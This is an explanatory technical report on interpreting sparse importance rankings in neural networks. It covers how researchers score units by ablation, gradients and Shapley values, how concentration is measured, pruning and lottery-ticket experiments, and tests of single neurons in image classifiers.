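# Sparse importance rankings in trained neural networks: what they show about efficiency, and how they are validated

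## Importance scores, sparse rankings and the claim of efficiency

A sparse importance ranking is a set of scores, one for each part of a trained neural network, in which a few parts hold most of the total. Engineers who want a smaller or faster network use such rankings to decide which parts to delete, a practice they call pruning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use them to decide which parts to study. The scores often come out very uneven, and it is tempting to read a good deal into that. The reasoning runs in three steps:

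1. A few units hold most of the importance.
2. Therefore the network relies on those few units.
3. Therefore the network has learned an efficient solution.

In this report, a unit is any part of a network that a researcher can score and remove, such as a weight, a neuron, a filter or an attention head.

Different papers make different parts of this argument. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scored the 17,216 filters of an image classifier and described the scores as "very sparse". Removing the 20 highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 8%, whereas removing 20 random ones changed nothing. The scores address whether importance is concentrated, and the removal test gives some support to the claim that the network relies on the top filters. Papers tend to make the step to efficiency only in passing. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025),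 a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, associates a high concentration of neuron activity with "more efficient use of network capacity", although activity is not the same thing as importance. In signal processing, *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) treats "efficiency of representation" as a synonym for sparsity. None of these papers makes the whole argument, and a reader who combines them to make it needs separate evidence for each step.

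### Networks, loss and gradients

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that training sets. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. In image networks, the usual unit is the filter, which slides across the picture and maps where a small pattern occurs.

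Most language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, whose neurons process each position separately. Every head and block reads from one shared channel and adds its output back into it, as Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Any later head or block can therefore use the output of any earlier one.

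The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a confident right answer has a loss near zero. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight or activation, which is the rate at which the loss would change under a very small adjustment. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because a slope describes only small changes around the current value, gradients provide limited information about the effect of removing a unit altogether.

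### How researchers score a unit

The cheapest score is weight magnitude. If unit $i$ has weights $w_{i1}, \dots, w_{im}$, then

$$I_i^{\text{weight}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}^2 .$$

The rationale for scoring filters by the size of their weights is that a filter with small weights presumably detects something less important (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*). The score can be computed without data or running the network. How well it tracks a unit's effect depends on how the network was trained. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) compared average absolute weights with measured contributions in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The two were almost uncorrelated in networks with just enough neurons for the task (about 50) and no penalty on large weights,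 but highly correlated with a penalty.

Ablation measures the effect directly. The researcher replaces the unit's activation $h_i(x)$ on input $x$ with some other value $r$, leaves the rest of the network alone, and records the average rise in loss:

$$I_i^{\text{ablation}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x;\, h_i \leftarrow r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x)\big].$$

There are three common choices of $r$:

- Zero ablation sets $r = 0$.
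- Mean ablation sets $r = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[h_i(x')]$, the unit's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets $r = h_i(x')$, the unit's value on another input $x'$.

The choice of replacement value matters because zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on a unit whose output never comes near it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled for this reason. Others prefer resampling because, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports, they argue that zeros and means both push the network too far from activations it could really have.

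Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a unit can damage a network's performance. Deletion removes the information that the unit carried about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or enter a state that training never prepared them for. Only deletion bears on how much the network needs the unit. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that harms the network least. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. By their account, most of the measured importance was an artefact of the replacement value. The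 artefact may also differ between units. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling disagree completely about the same neurons.

Ablating every unit in turn takes at least one run of the network per unit. A first-order estimate avoids this by extending the slope of the loss in a straight line down to zero activation:

$$L(h_i = 0) \approx L(h_i) - h_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I_i^{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,h_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}(x)\right| .$$

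The score is activation times gradient, and a single backward pass, as used in training, computes it for all units at once. Scores that estimate a unit's effect without removing it are called attribution scores. Molchanov and colleagues derived the estimate for filters, and *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses the same product for attention heads.

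*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports that straight-line estimates of importance in image classifiers of moderate size correlate very highly with the ranking from actual removal. Results from language models are less reassuring. Li and Subramani scored heads and MLP blocks in five models with two attribution methods, both of which multiply a change in activation by a gradient or a gradient-like signal. The two sets of scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' sets of top components overlapped by 23% of their union, while one method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Such rankings may therefore reflect the method at least as much as the task.

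All the scores so far treat a unit alone, with every other unit in place. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, instead averages a unit's contribution over every possible set of companions. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the units in $S$ remain. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

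Equivalently, one can add the units to an empty network one at a time, record how much performance changes when unit $i$ is added, and average that change over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou chose this score because it is the only way of dividing up the network's performance that satisfies certain fairness conditions. These conditions require that a unit that never changes performance gets zero, that interchangeable units get equal shares, and that the scores for two performance measures add up to the score for their sum. The number of sets $S$ doubles with every extra unit, so researchers estimate the score from a sample of random orders. They must also choose a replacement value for the absent units; Ghorbani and Zou used the mean.

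### Measuring concentration

Given a list of scores, the next task is to express how unevenly they fall. Some scores can be negative, because removing a unit occasionally improves the network, and researchers usually take absolute values first. Let $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ be the sorted scores and $T$ their total. The top-$k$ share is the fraction of the total that the $k$ largest scores hold:

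$$\text{share}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} s_{(j)} .$$

The Gini coefficient, which economists devised to measure inequality of wealth, uses the whole list:

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s_{(j)}}{T}\left(\frac{n-j+\frac12}{n}\right).$$

It is 0 when all scores are equal and reaches its maximum, $1 - 1/n$, when one unit holds everything. The participation ratio turns the same list into an effective number of units:

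$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} .$$

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits this measure to Bell and Dean (1970). *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) applies it to attention heads, where the ratio is $r$ if $r$ heads share the total equally and the rest have nothing. Recent work on language models also uses the simpler measures. For example, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports the top-1 share and the Gini coefficient of attention heads.

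Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six conditions, and only the Gini coefficient met all of them. The measure must fall when some of a higher-scoring unit's score moves to a lower-scoring unit, or when every unit's score increases by the same amount. It must stay the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant, or when the whole list is duplicated. It must rise when one unit's score grows without limit, or when units with a score of zero join the list.

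That last condition is reasonable for wealth or signals, but it is a problem for networks because it makes the Gini coefficient depend on network size. If ten units share all the importance equally, the coefficient is 0.5 in a network of 20 units and 0.99 in a network of 1,000, while the participation ratio is 10 in both. A researcher can therefore raise the Gini coefficient by starting with a larger network, or by counting dead units, without changing the units that matter. Noise in the scores also lifts the coefficient above zero, since noisy scores are never exactly equal.

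### Reliance: necessary and sufficient sets

To say that a network relies on a few units is to make a claim about sets of units, and a list of individual scores does not contain that information. The claim can take two forms. Fix a behaviour, a performance measure $V$, and a threshold $\tau$ below which the behaviour counts as lost. Then

- a set $S$ is *necessary* if removing it destroys the behaviour: $V(N\setminus S) < \tau$;
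- a set $S$ is *sufficient* if it preserves the behaviour when everything else is gone: $V(S) \ge \tau$.

The whole network trivially meets both definitions, so only small sets are interesting. Removing any large enough set will also do some harm, whatever its role, and a fair test therefore needs a comparison. Li and Subramani remove a matched control, a random set of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and define

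$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(S\ \text{removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})} .$$

The value is positive when removing $S$ costs more accuracy than removing the control does.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two logic gates. In an AND gate, the output needs both A and B, so removing either one destroys it, but neither can produce it alone. In an OR gate, either input can produce the output alone, so removing just one has no effect. Because of this redundancy, any method that removes units one at a time will make both A and B look useless. A related complication is self-repair, where later parts of the network compensate for the missing unit during the same run.

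This kind of redundancy is easy to find in trained networks. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined a classifier that uses 9,216 neurons of the language model BERT to distinguish machine-written from human text. Replacing a selected set of detection neurons with their means lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators. Replacing random neurons had a similarly small effect, because thousands of other neurons carried overlapping information. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single readable unit had a negligible effect on a language model's predictions. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", since the model spreads each feature over many units. Low-scoring units can also matter collectively. In image classifiers, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important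 Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the neurons with the largest weights dominated individually, while those with smaller weights mattered increasingly as a group.

There may also be several sufficient sets, and which ones qualify depends on the threshold. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of networks built on the wiring diagrams of nervous systems, recovered a known sufficient set and also found alternatives of 148 and 149 neurons that passed only under a looser tolerance. It concludes that there is a family of sufficient sets for a given task and tolerance, and that the search for one minimal circuit (a subset of units and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour) is misconceived. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on what ablation can establish. If removing a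 circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, this shows that the circuit affects the behaviour on those prompts, but not that the behaviour resides only there.

Researchers score single units because a large network has too many sets of units to test. The image network VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, as Molchanov and colleagues point out, and hence $2^{4224}$ subsets. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, note that finding the most important group of neurons exactly is NP-hard, and that the available shortcuts can all miss the right group. Ranking single units is one such shortcut. It is a sensible place to start looking for a small necessary or sufficient set, but the set then needs its own test.

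### Three meanings of efficiency

A solution is efficient if it does the task with few resources, and at least three different resources are in play.

Efficiency most often means that few units suffice, as measured by the size of the smallest sufficient set. Pruning aims at this directly. Molchanov and colleagues state the problem as minimizing the change in loss under a fixed limit on the number of non-zero parameters. Engineers care about this because a smaller set can save memory and computing time.

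**Parameter norm.** A network can also be economical by keeping its weights small overall, as measured by the L1 norm, $\sum_j |w_j|$, or the L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. Training often includes a penalty on one of these norms, a technique called regularisation.

**Description length** is the number of bits needed to describe, to a given accuracy, what the network computes. A layer with a thousand identical weights has a short description, one number and a count, even if every weight ranks as equally important.

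Some evidence links low weight norm to concentrated importance. Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons and computed Shapley values for each neuron. With a penalty on weight size, removing the top 40 contributors reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did no harm. Without a penalty, removing the top 40 still left 50% accuracy. They describe the effect of the penalty as a "constrained use of resources", which seems fair for their networks, since 40 neurons were enough. But they also point out that the networks without a penalty were more robust to internal damage.

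A concentrated ranking, however, does not reliably imply small or few weights. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated attribution scores were across an image's pixels. Training on deliberately distorted images raised the coefficient by 0.06 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.004 for an L1 penalty on the weights. They concluded that sparse attributions in deep networks need not come from sparse weights. Their scores are for inputs rather than internal units, but the same point can be shown for neurons with simple algebra. For the common type of neuron that outputs its weighted sum when positive and zero otherwise, multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's ablation, first-order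 and Shapley scores also stay the same, but the parameter norm changes.

### One network, three rankings

A network small enough to check by hand can keep these properties apart. It is artificial, so it can establish only that they diverge in principle; how far they diverge in trained networks is a matter for experiment. Let four units $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ produce the output

$$y = \min(1,\, a+b) + 0.2\,c + (d - 10),$$

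and let $a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 10$ on every input that the researcher scores, so that $y = 1.2$. Units $a$ and $b$ are redundant, because either of them brings the first term to its ceiling. Unit $c$ makes a small contribution of its own. Unit $d$ has a large constant activation which the network's fixed term of $-10$ cancels exactly, so it carries no information about the input. Here the importance of a unit is the size of the change in $y$ when it goes.

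| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Top-1 share | Gini coefficient | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, one unit at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 98% | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| The same, but with $d$ set to its mean | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values, with $d$ set to its mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 42% | 0.375 | 2.67 |

Under zero ablation, $d$ looks far more important than the other units, and the Gini coefficient is close to 0.75, the maximum for four units. The score of 10 is entirely what Li and Janson call spoofing, because $d$ had no information to delete and the damage comes from replacing its value with zero, which the rest of the network never otherwise receives from it. The first-order estimate gives the same four scores, because the first term is flat at $a + b = 2$ and the slopes for $a$ and $b$ are zero.

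Setting $d$ to its mean of 10 doesn't change the output, so $d$ scores zero and $c$ accounts for the entire total. The ranking is now as sparse as possible, yet removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers $y$ by 1, five times as much as removing $c$. (The example still replaces $a$, $b$ and $c$ with zero, assuming that zero represents an absent feature. Mean ablation of all four units would give four zero scores, since none of them varies across the scored inputs.)

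Shapley values account for this. In a random order of arrival, $a$ contributes 1 if it comes before $b$, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.5. The same is true of $b$. The ranking reverses, and the Gini coefficient falls by half.

To see which units the network relies on, suppose the behaviour counts as intact while $y$ is at least 1, and removing $d$ means setting it to its mean. Then $a$ alone is a sufficient set, $b$ alone is another, and the two together form a necessary set. Unit $c$, which held 100% of the importance in the middle row, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Even equal Shapley values do not show whether two units each supply part of a term or can each supply all of it. If the first term were $0.5a + 0.5b$, the Shapley values would be exactly the same, but losing $a$ alone would lower $y$ by 0.5, whereas in the original network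 it leaves $y$ unchanged.

The network $y' = a + 0.2c$ gives the same output as the original on every scored input and is more efficient in three ways. It uses two units instead of four, its formula is shorter, and the sum of its squared weights is 1.04, against 103.04 for the original with the constant included. Yet its ranking under zero ablation is less sparse, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The smaller network's scores are 1 and 0.2, which give a coefficient of 0.33, where the maximum for two units is 0.5. The original's coefficient is near its maximum because of the most wasteful part of the network, a large activation that a large constant cancels.

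## Pruned image classifiers and lottery tickets

Engineers can delete most of the weights in many trained image classifiers with little or no loss of accuracy. Most pruning studies rank individual weights. Their results are the oldest evidence for treating a sparse ranking as a sign of efficiency, because a network that does as well with a tenth of its weights seems to have needed only that tenth. But nearly every pruning experiment retrains the network after deleting weights and before measuring accuracy, which weakens this inference.

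### Second derivatives and weight size

In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed scoring each weight by its saliency, the rise in training error that would follow from deleting it. Deleting every weight in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect. If $E$ is the error and each weight $u_i$ changes by $\delta u_i$, then

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \text{higher-order terms},$$

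where $g_i$ is the slope of the error for weight $i$ and the second derivatives $h_{ij}$ describe how that slope changes as weight $j$ changes. Training ends near a minimum, where the slopes are zero, so the first sum drops out. They also assumed that weights do not interact, which removes the third sum, and that the higher-order terms are negligible. Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta u_k = -u_k$, which leaves

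$$s_k = \tfrac12\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2 .$$

A small weight can therefore score higher than a large one if the error curves much more steeply in its direction.

Le Cun and colleagues tested saliency-based pruning on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that recognised handwritten digits. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliency scores predicted the damage well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the network. After that it underestimated the damage, partly because interactions between weights, which the scores neglected, became more important. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in performance, so the number of expendable weights depended on whether the remaining ones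 could adjust.

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) objected to the assumption that weights do not interact. They argued that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. They said the same of deleting the smallest weights, since a small weight can be necessary for low error. Their own method used all the second derivatives.

Deleting weights by size nevertheless became the standard method because it takes so little computation. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values and then fine-tunes the network by training the remaining weights a little longer. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) reran a well-known 2015 version. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, pruning 95% of a VGG-19 network's convolutional weights (those in its filters) lowered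 its accuracy from 93.5% to 93.3%. On the 100-class version of the data, the same level of pruning lowered the accuracy of a different network, PreResNet-110, from 77.0% to 68.6%.

How far a network can shrink depends on how oversized it is for its task. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured what share of weights magnitude pruning could remove in one step, with retraining, before accuracy fell below that of the full network. The limit was 93.1% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but 67.2% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 300 papers in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* and found reductions in model size of 10 to 100 times without significant loss of accuracy. They add that many of the results can't be compared because the tasks and test settings differ.

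### The lottery ticket experiment

If a network works with 5% of its weights, one might expect to save the cost of training the rest. Earlier attempts had failed: pruned networks trained from scratch usually ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the starting values were to blame, and tested this as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights $\theta_0$.
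2. Train it, which produces weights $\theta_T$.
3. Prune the smallest trained weights, and record the result as a mask $m$, with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight deleted.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to the values they had in $\theta_0$.
5. Retrain this small network, $m \odot \theta_0$, with the deleted weights fixed at zero.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialised network contains a smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can be trained on its own to match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. To find winning tickets, Frankle and Carbin trained the full network, pruned it, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. They usually repeated this cycle many times, pruning about 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so that ten rounds left about 11% of the original weights.

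Frankle and Carbin's simplest network, LeNet, had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of those weights reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on images kept out of training) 38% sooner than the full network. With further pruning, accuracy stayed above the full network's until only 3.6% of the weights were left. As a control, they kept the same connections as in the tickets but gave them new random starting weights instead of the original ones. These networks began to lose accuracy with 21% of the weights remaining, against 2.9% for the tickets. The surviving weights also moved further during training than the others did, so they had not simply started close to their final values.

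At the usual learning rate (the size of the training steps), the procedure found no winning tickets in two larger networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-18. Frankle and Carbin then added warmup, a gradual increase of the learning rate from zero, and found tickets in VGG-19 that matched the full network with as little as 1.5% of its weights. ResNet-18 required a lower learning rate as well. Liu and colleagues also found that the results depended on the learning rate. At the usual rate, rewound and new random starting weights led to accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other at every pruning level they tried. At a tenth of that rate, rewound weights gave up to 1.2 points higher accuracy, but the accuracy of the unpruned ResNet-50 fell from 93.5% to 91.1%.

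Frankle and colleagues describe a more general fix from later work, which rewinds the surviving weights to $\theta_t$, their values a short way into training, instead of to $\theta_0$. Accuracy improves as $t$ increases from zero and soon levels off. In larger networks, the subnetwork's success therefore depends partly on training as well as on a lucky initialization, since the mask comes from the end of training and the weights from after its start.

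A ticket is efficient only in having few non-zero weights. It saves no training, because finding it involves training the full network, often 15 times or more. *No Free Prune* (2024) remarks that this defeats the original purpose of finding small networks that can be trained, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems. The finished network may also run no faster than the original, since scattered zeros bring no speedup without specialised hardware or software.

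### Testing the ranking against random choices

A pruned network's good performance supports the ranking that chose its weights only if a matched control performs worse. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, ran such controls on lottery tickets and on two methods that score weights before training. One of these, SNIP, multiplies each weight by its gradient, much like the first-order estimate for activations. In the first control, they computed the rankings from corrupted data, with scrambled pixels and random labels, and then trained the pruned networks on the real images. In the second, they shuffled each mask within its layer, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in random positions. Neither control reduced accuracy.

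What mattered was how many weights each layer kept. Su and colleagues therefore wrote down a simple rule for the layer densities and chose the weights at random. In a ResNet with $L$ layers, layer $l$ keeps a fraction of its weights roughly proportional to

$$(L-l+1)^2 + (L-l+1),$$

so later layers lose more. These "random tickets" generally did about as well as the methods with a ranking, and occasionally far better. With 98% of VGG-19's weights gone, lottery tickets fell to chance on CIFAR-10, since magnitude pruning can leave some layers almost empty, while random tickets reached 92.5%. A random control that ignores layer densities would have missed this and made the rankings look better than they were.

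The tests mostly covered one-shot pruning, which deletes weights in a single round. The one method that passed retrains the surviving weights from their trained values rather than rewinding them to their initial values. Shuffling the trained values among the surviving positions in each layer reduced accuracy, so training had stored information in particular weights.

Frankle and colleagues found the same contrast. Before training, they could shuffle the masks of four scoring methods within each layer, or redraw the starting weights, without lowering accuracy. With one of the methods, GraSP, they could even keep the weights it ranked lowest. With magnitude pruning after training, however, both shuffling and new starting weights lowered accuracy. When they applied three of the early methods later in training, accuracy improved and shuffling lowered it more. A ranking computed from a trained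 network can therefore contain information about individual weights that layer densities do not capture. This may also be possible before training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports a search method whose tickets, including some chosen before training, outperform their shuffled versions, especially when few weights remain.

The evidence for importance rankings is weaker when whole filters are pruned. Liu and colleagues took the small architectures produced by six methods that prune filters, channels or blocks, and trained them from new random weights. They used two training budgets, one matching the large network's number of passes through the data and the other roughly matching its total computation. With the second, larger budget, the new networks usually equalled or beat the fine-tuned ones, so the "important" weights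 inherited from the large network brought no advantage for these methods. When individual weights were pruned on ImageNet, however, fine-tuning the remaining weights was mostly better than training from scratch. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer pruning methods also beat training from scratch.

The rankings could still show where a network was too large. When one method removed 60% of the channels in VGG-16, it kept all 128 in the fourth layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh. VGG architectures found this way needed about a fifth as many parameters as uniformly pruned ones of equal accuracy. On ResNets and DenseNets there was often no such advantage, because the method pruned their layers nearly uniformly.

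Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, compared random removal of filters with six importance scores. With each method, they removed the same fraction of filters from every layer of VGG-16 and fine-tuned as they went. With half the filters gone and only a tenth of the ImageNet data used for the final fine-tuning, the six scores gave accuracies from 54.3% to 59.3%, and random choice gave 56.9%. Fine-tuning on all the data narrowed the range to 66.3–67.6%, with random choice at 67.0%. They credit the recovery to the network's plasticity (its ability to adjust to the loss of filters) rather than to the scores. This is compatible with Ghorbani and Zou's results, because they removed the highest-ranked filters and measured the damage, whereas Mittal and colleagues removed low-ranked filters and let the network recover.

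| Experiment | Accuracy with the ranking's choice | Accuracy of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues: ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, 98% of weights removed | 88.9% (lottery ticket) | 89.1% (random weights, set layer densities) |
| Su and colleagues: ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, 95% of weights removed | 93.0% (trained values kept) | 91.3% (trained values shuffled within layers) |
| Liu and colleagues: VGG-11, ImageNet, 50% of channels removed | 68.6% (fine-tuned) | 71.2% (new starting weights) |
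| Liu and colleagues: ResNet-50, ImageNet, 60% of convolutional weights removed | 76.1% (fine-tuned) | 74.9% (new starting weights) |
| Mittal and colleagues: VGG-16, ImageNet, 50% of filters removed | 67.6% (best of six scores) | 67.0% (random filters) |

### Removing the largest weights

Pruning normally removes the lowest-ranked parts of a network, but *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) also removed the highest-ranked ones. The paper uses "neurons" to mean single weights. The study sorted all the weights of LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by absolute value, divided them into ten equal bands, set one band to zero and kept it at zero for 20 more passes through the training data.

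The networks recovered from losing any band except the top one, and some ended up more accurate than before. Without the top 10%, the two ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance. (The abstract gives a smaller drop, to 10–20% below the baseline.) When the top 10% was divided more finely, the lasting damage in the ResNets came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the top 10%.

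The study suggests that the network may fail to recover from losing the top 10% of its weights partly because zeroing and freezing them removes a substantial part of its capacity. The result may therefore not show that a few particular weights are irreplaceable. The number of missing weights alone cannot explain the failure, since every band contained the same number, and Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 to 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a random tenth of its weights. The position of the missing weights may matter more. Standard initialisation gives larger weights to layers with fewer inputs, so removing the largest weights across the whole network could remove a large share of a few small layers and block the path through them. A control that removed the same number of weights from each layer at random would test this. The study gives no estimates of variance, so the exact width of the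 critical band is uncertain.

A weight's size was a poor guide to how much removing it changed accuracy. Only about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the top tenth by effect on accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. This comparison is shaky for the ResNets, because removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise.

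### What a network uses and what it could learn to use

The experiments above measure the accuracy of a pruned network under different conditions, and the conditions answer different questions:

- Testing $m \odot \theta_T$ immediately shows whether the trained network can already do the task with the surviving weights alone. This is the test of a sufficient set.
- Fine-tuning from $m \odot \theta_T$ shows whether the network can recover when its surviving weights change.
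- Training from $m \odot \theta_0$, or from new random weights, shows whether the small network can learn the task at all.

Most compression figures come from the second condition, so they do not show that the original network relied only on the weights that survived. Recovery also does not prove that pruning destroyed the original mechanism. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on several tasks, each of which was to decide whether certain input bits contained an odd number of ones. They removed the neurons that mattered least for one task, measured by ablating one neuron at a time, and accuracy on that task soon fell as more were removed. Another 1,000 training steps restored it at higher levels of pruning. That is too few steps to learn the task from nothing, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. Often, though,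 a little training also restored some ability on a second task that the pruning was meant to remove, because the remaining neurons still held part of the mechanism for that task.

Prunability plausibly shows that a trained network contains a compact solution. Fine-tuning is short compared with the original training, and when individual weights are pruned, it often works better than retraining the smaller network from scratch. The compact solution is therefore usually close to the one training found. The positions of the surviving weights also matter after training. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that training a large network works by finding and training a well-initialised subset of its weights. If so, the other weights would do little more than raise the chance that the network contains such a subset. Frankle and Carbin say they have not tested this conjecture.

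The same results also show that the dense network was inefficient. If 93% of its weights can be removed without loss, it had about fourteen times as many as it needed, and the efficient network is the one the engineer produced by pruning. Even that network is efficient mainly in its number of weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the parameter norm, so the norm does not fall in proportion. Description length may not either, because the positions of the surviving weights must also be recorded. If 5% survive in arbitrary positions, this record takes about 0.29 bits for every weight in the original network. For a random ticket, the record needs only the density rule and the seed of a random number generator, but such a ticket has no importance ranking.

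Successfully pruning a trained network is therefore evidence that a small solution exists, and often that one lies near the trained network, but not that training had already found it. The same is true when researchers prune the attention heads of language models. Networks trained with few weights from the start are different, because the small network itself learned the task.

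## Single neurons in image classifiers

Deleting neurons from a trained classifier and immediately measuring the damage tests reliance more directly than pruning and retraining. Researchers first used this test to check the natural guess that a network recognises a class, such as cats, by means of neurons that respond almost only to images of that class. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, call the ones for cats "cat neurons".

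### Class selectivity and damage

Class selectivity measures how strongly a neuron favours one class. Take the neuron's average activation on each class of images. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

Activations in these networks are never negative, so the value runs from 0, for a neuron with the same average on every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one class. A neuron with an average activation of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The formula uses only activations, so a neuron can score 1 even if later layers don't use its output.

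Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared each neuron's selectivity with the rise in loss from ablating it. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, and treated each filter as a neuron in the last two. They ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero, because replacing activations with the mean did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for digits. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective filters were no more important than others. The results were similar with mutual information, which measures how much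 a neuron's activation reveals about the class and so can be high for neurons that respond to several classes.

The mismatch may arise partly because a neuron's strongest responses account for little of its effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) ablated every filter of a ResNet-50, one at a time. The 0.2% of images that activated a filter most strongly accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect on accuracy and loss.

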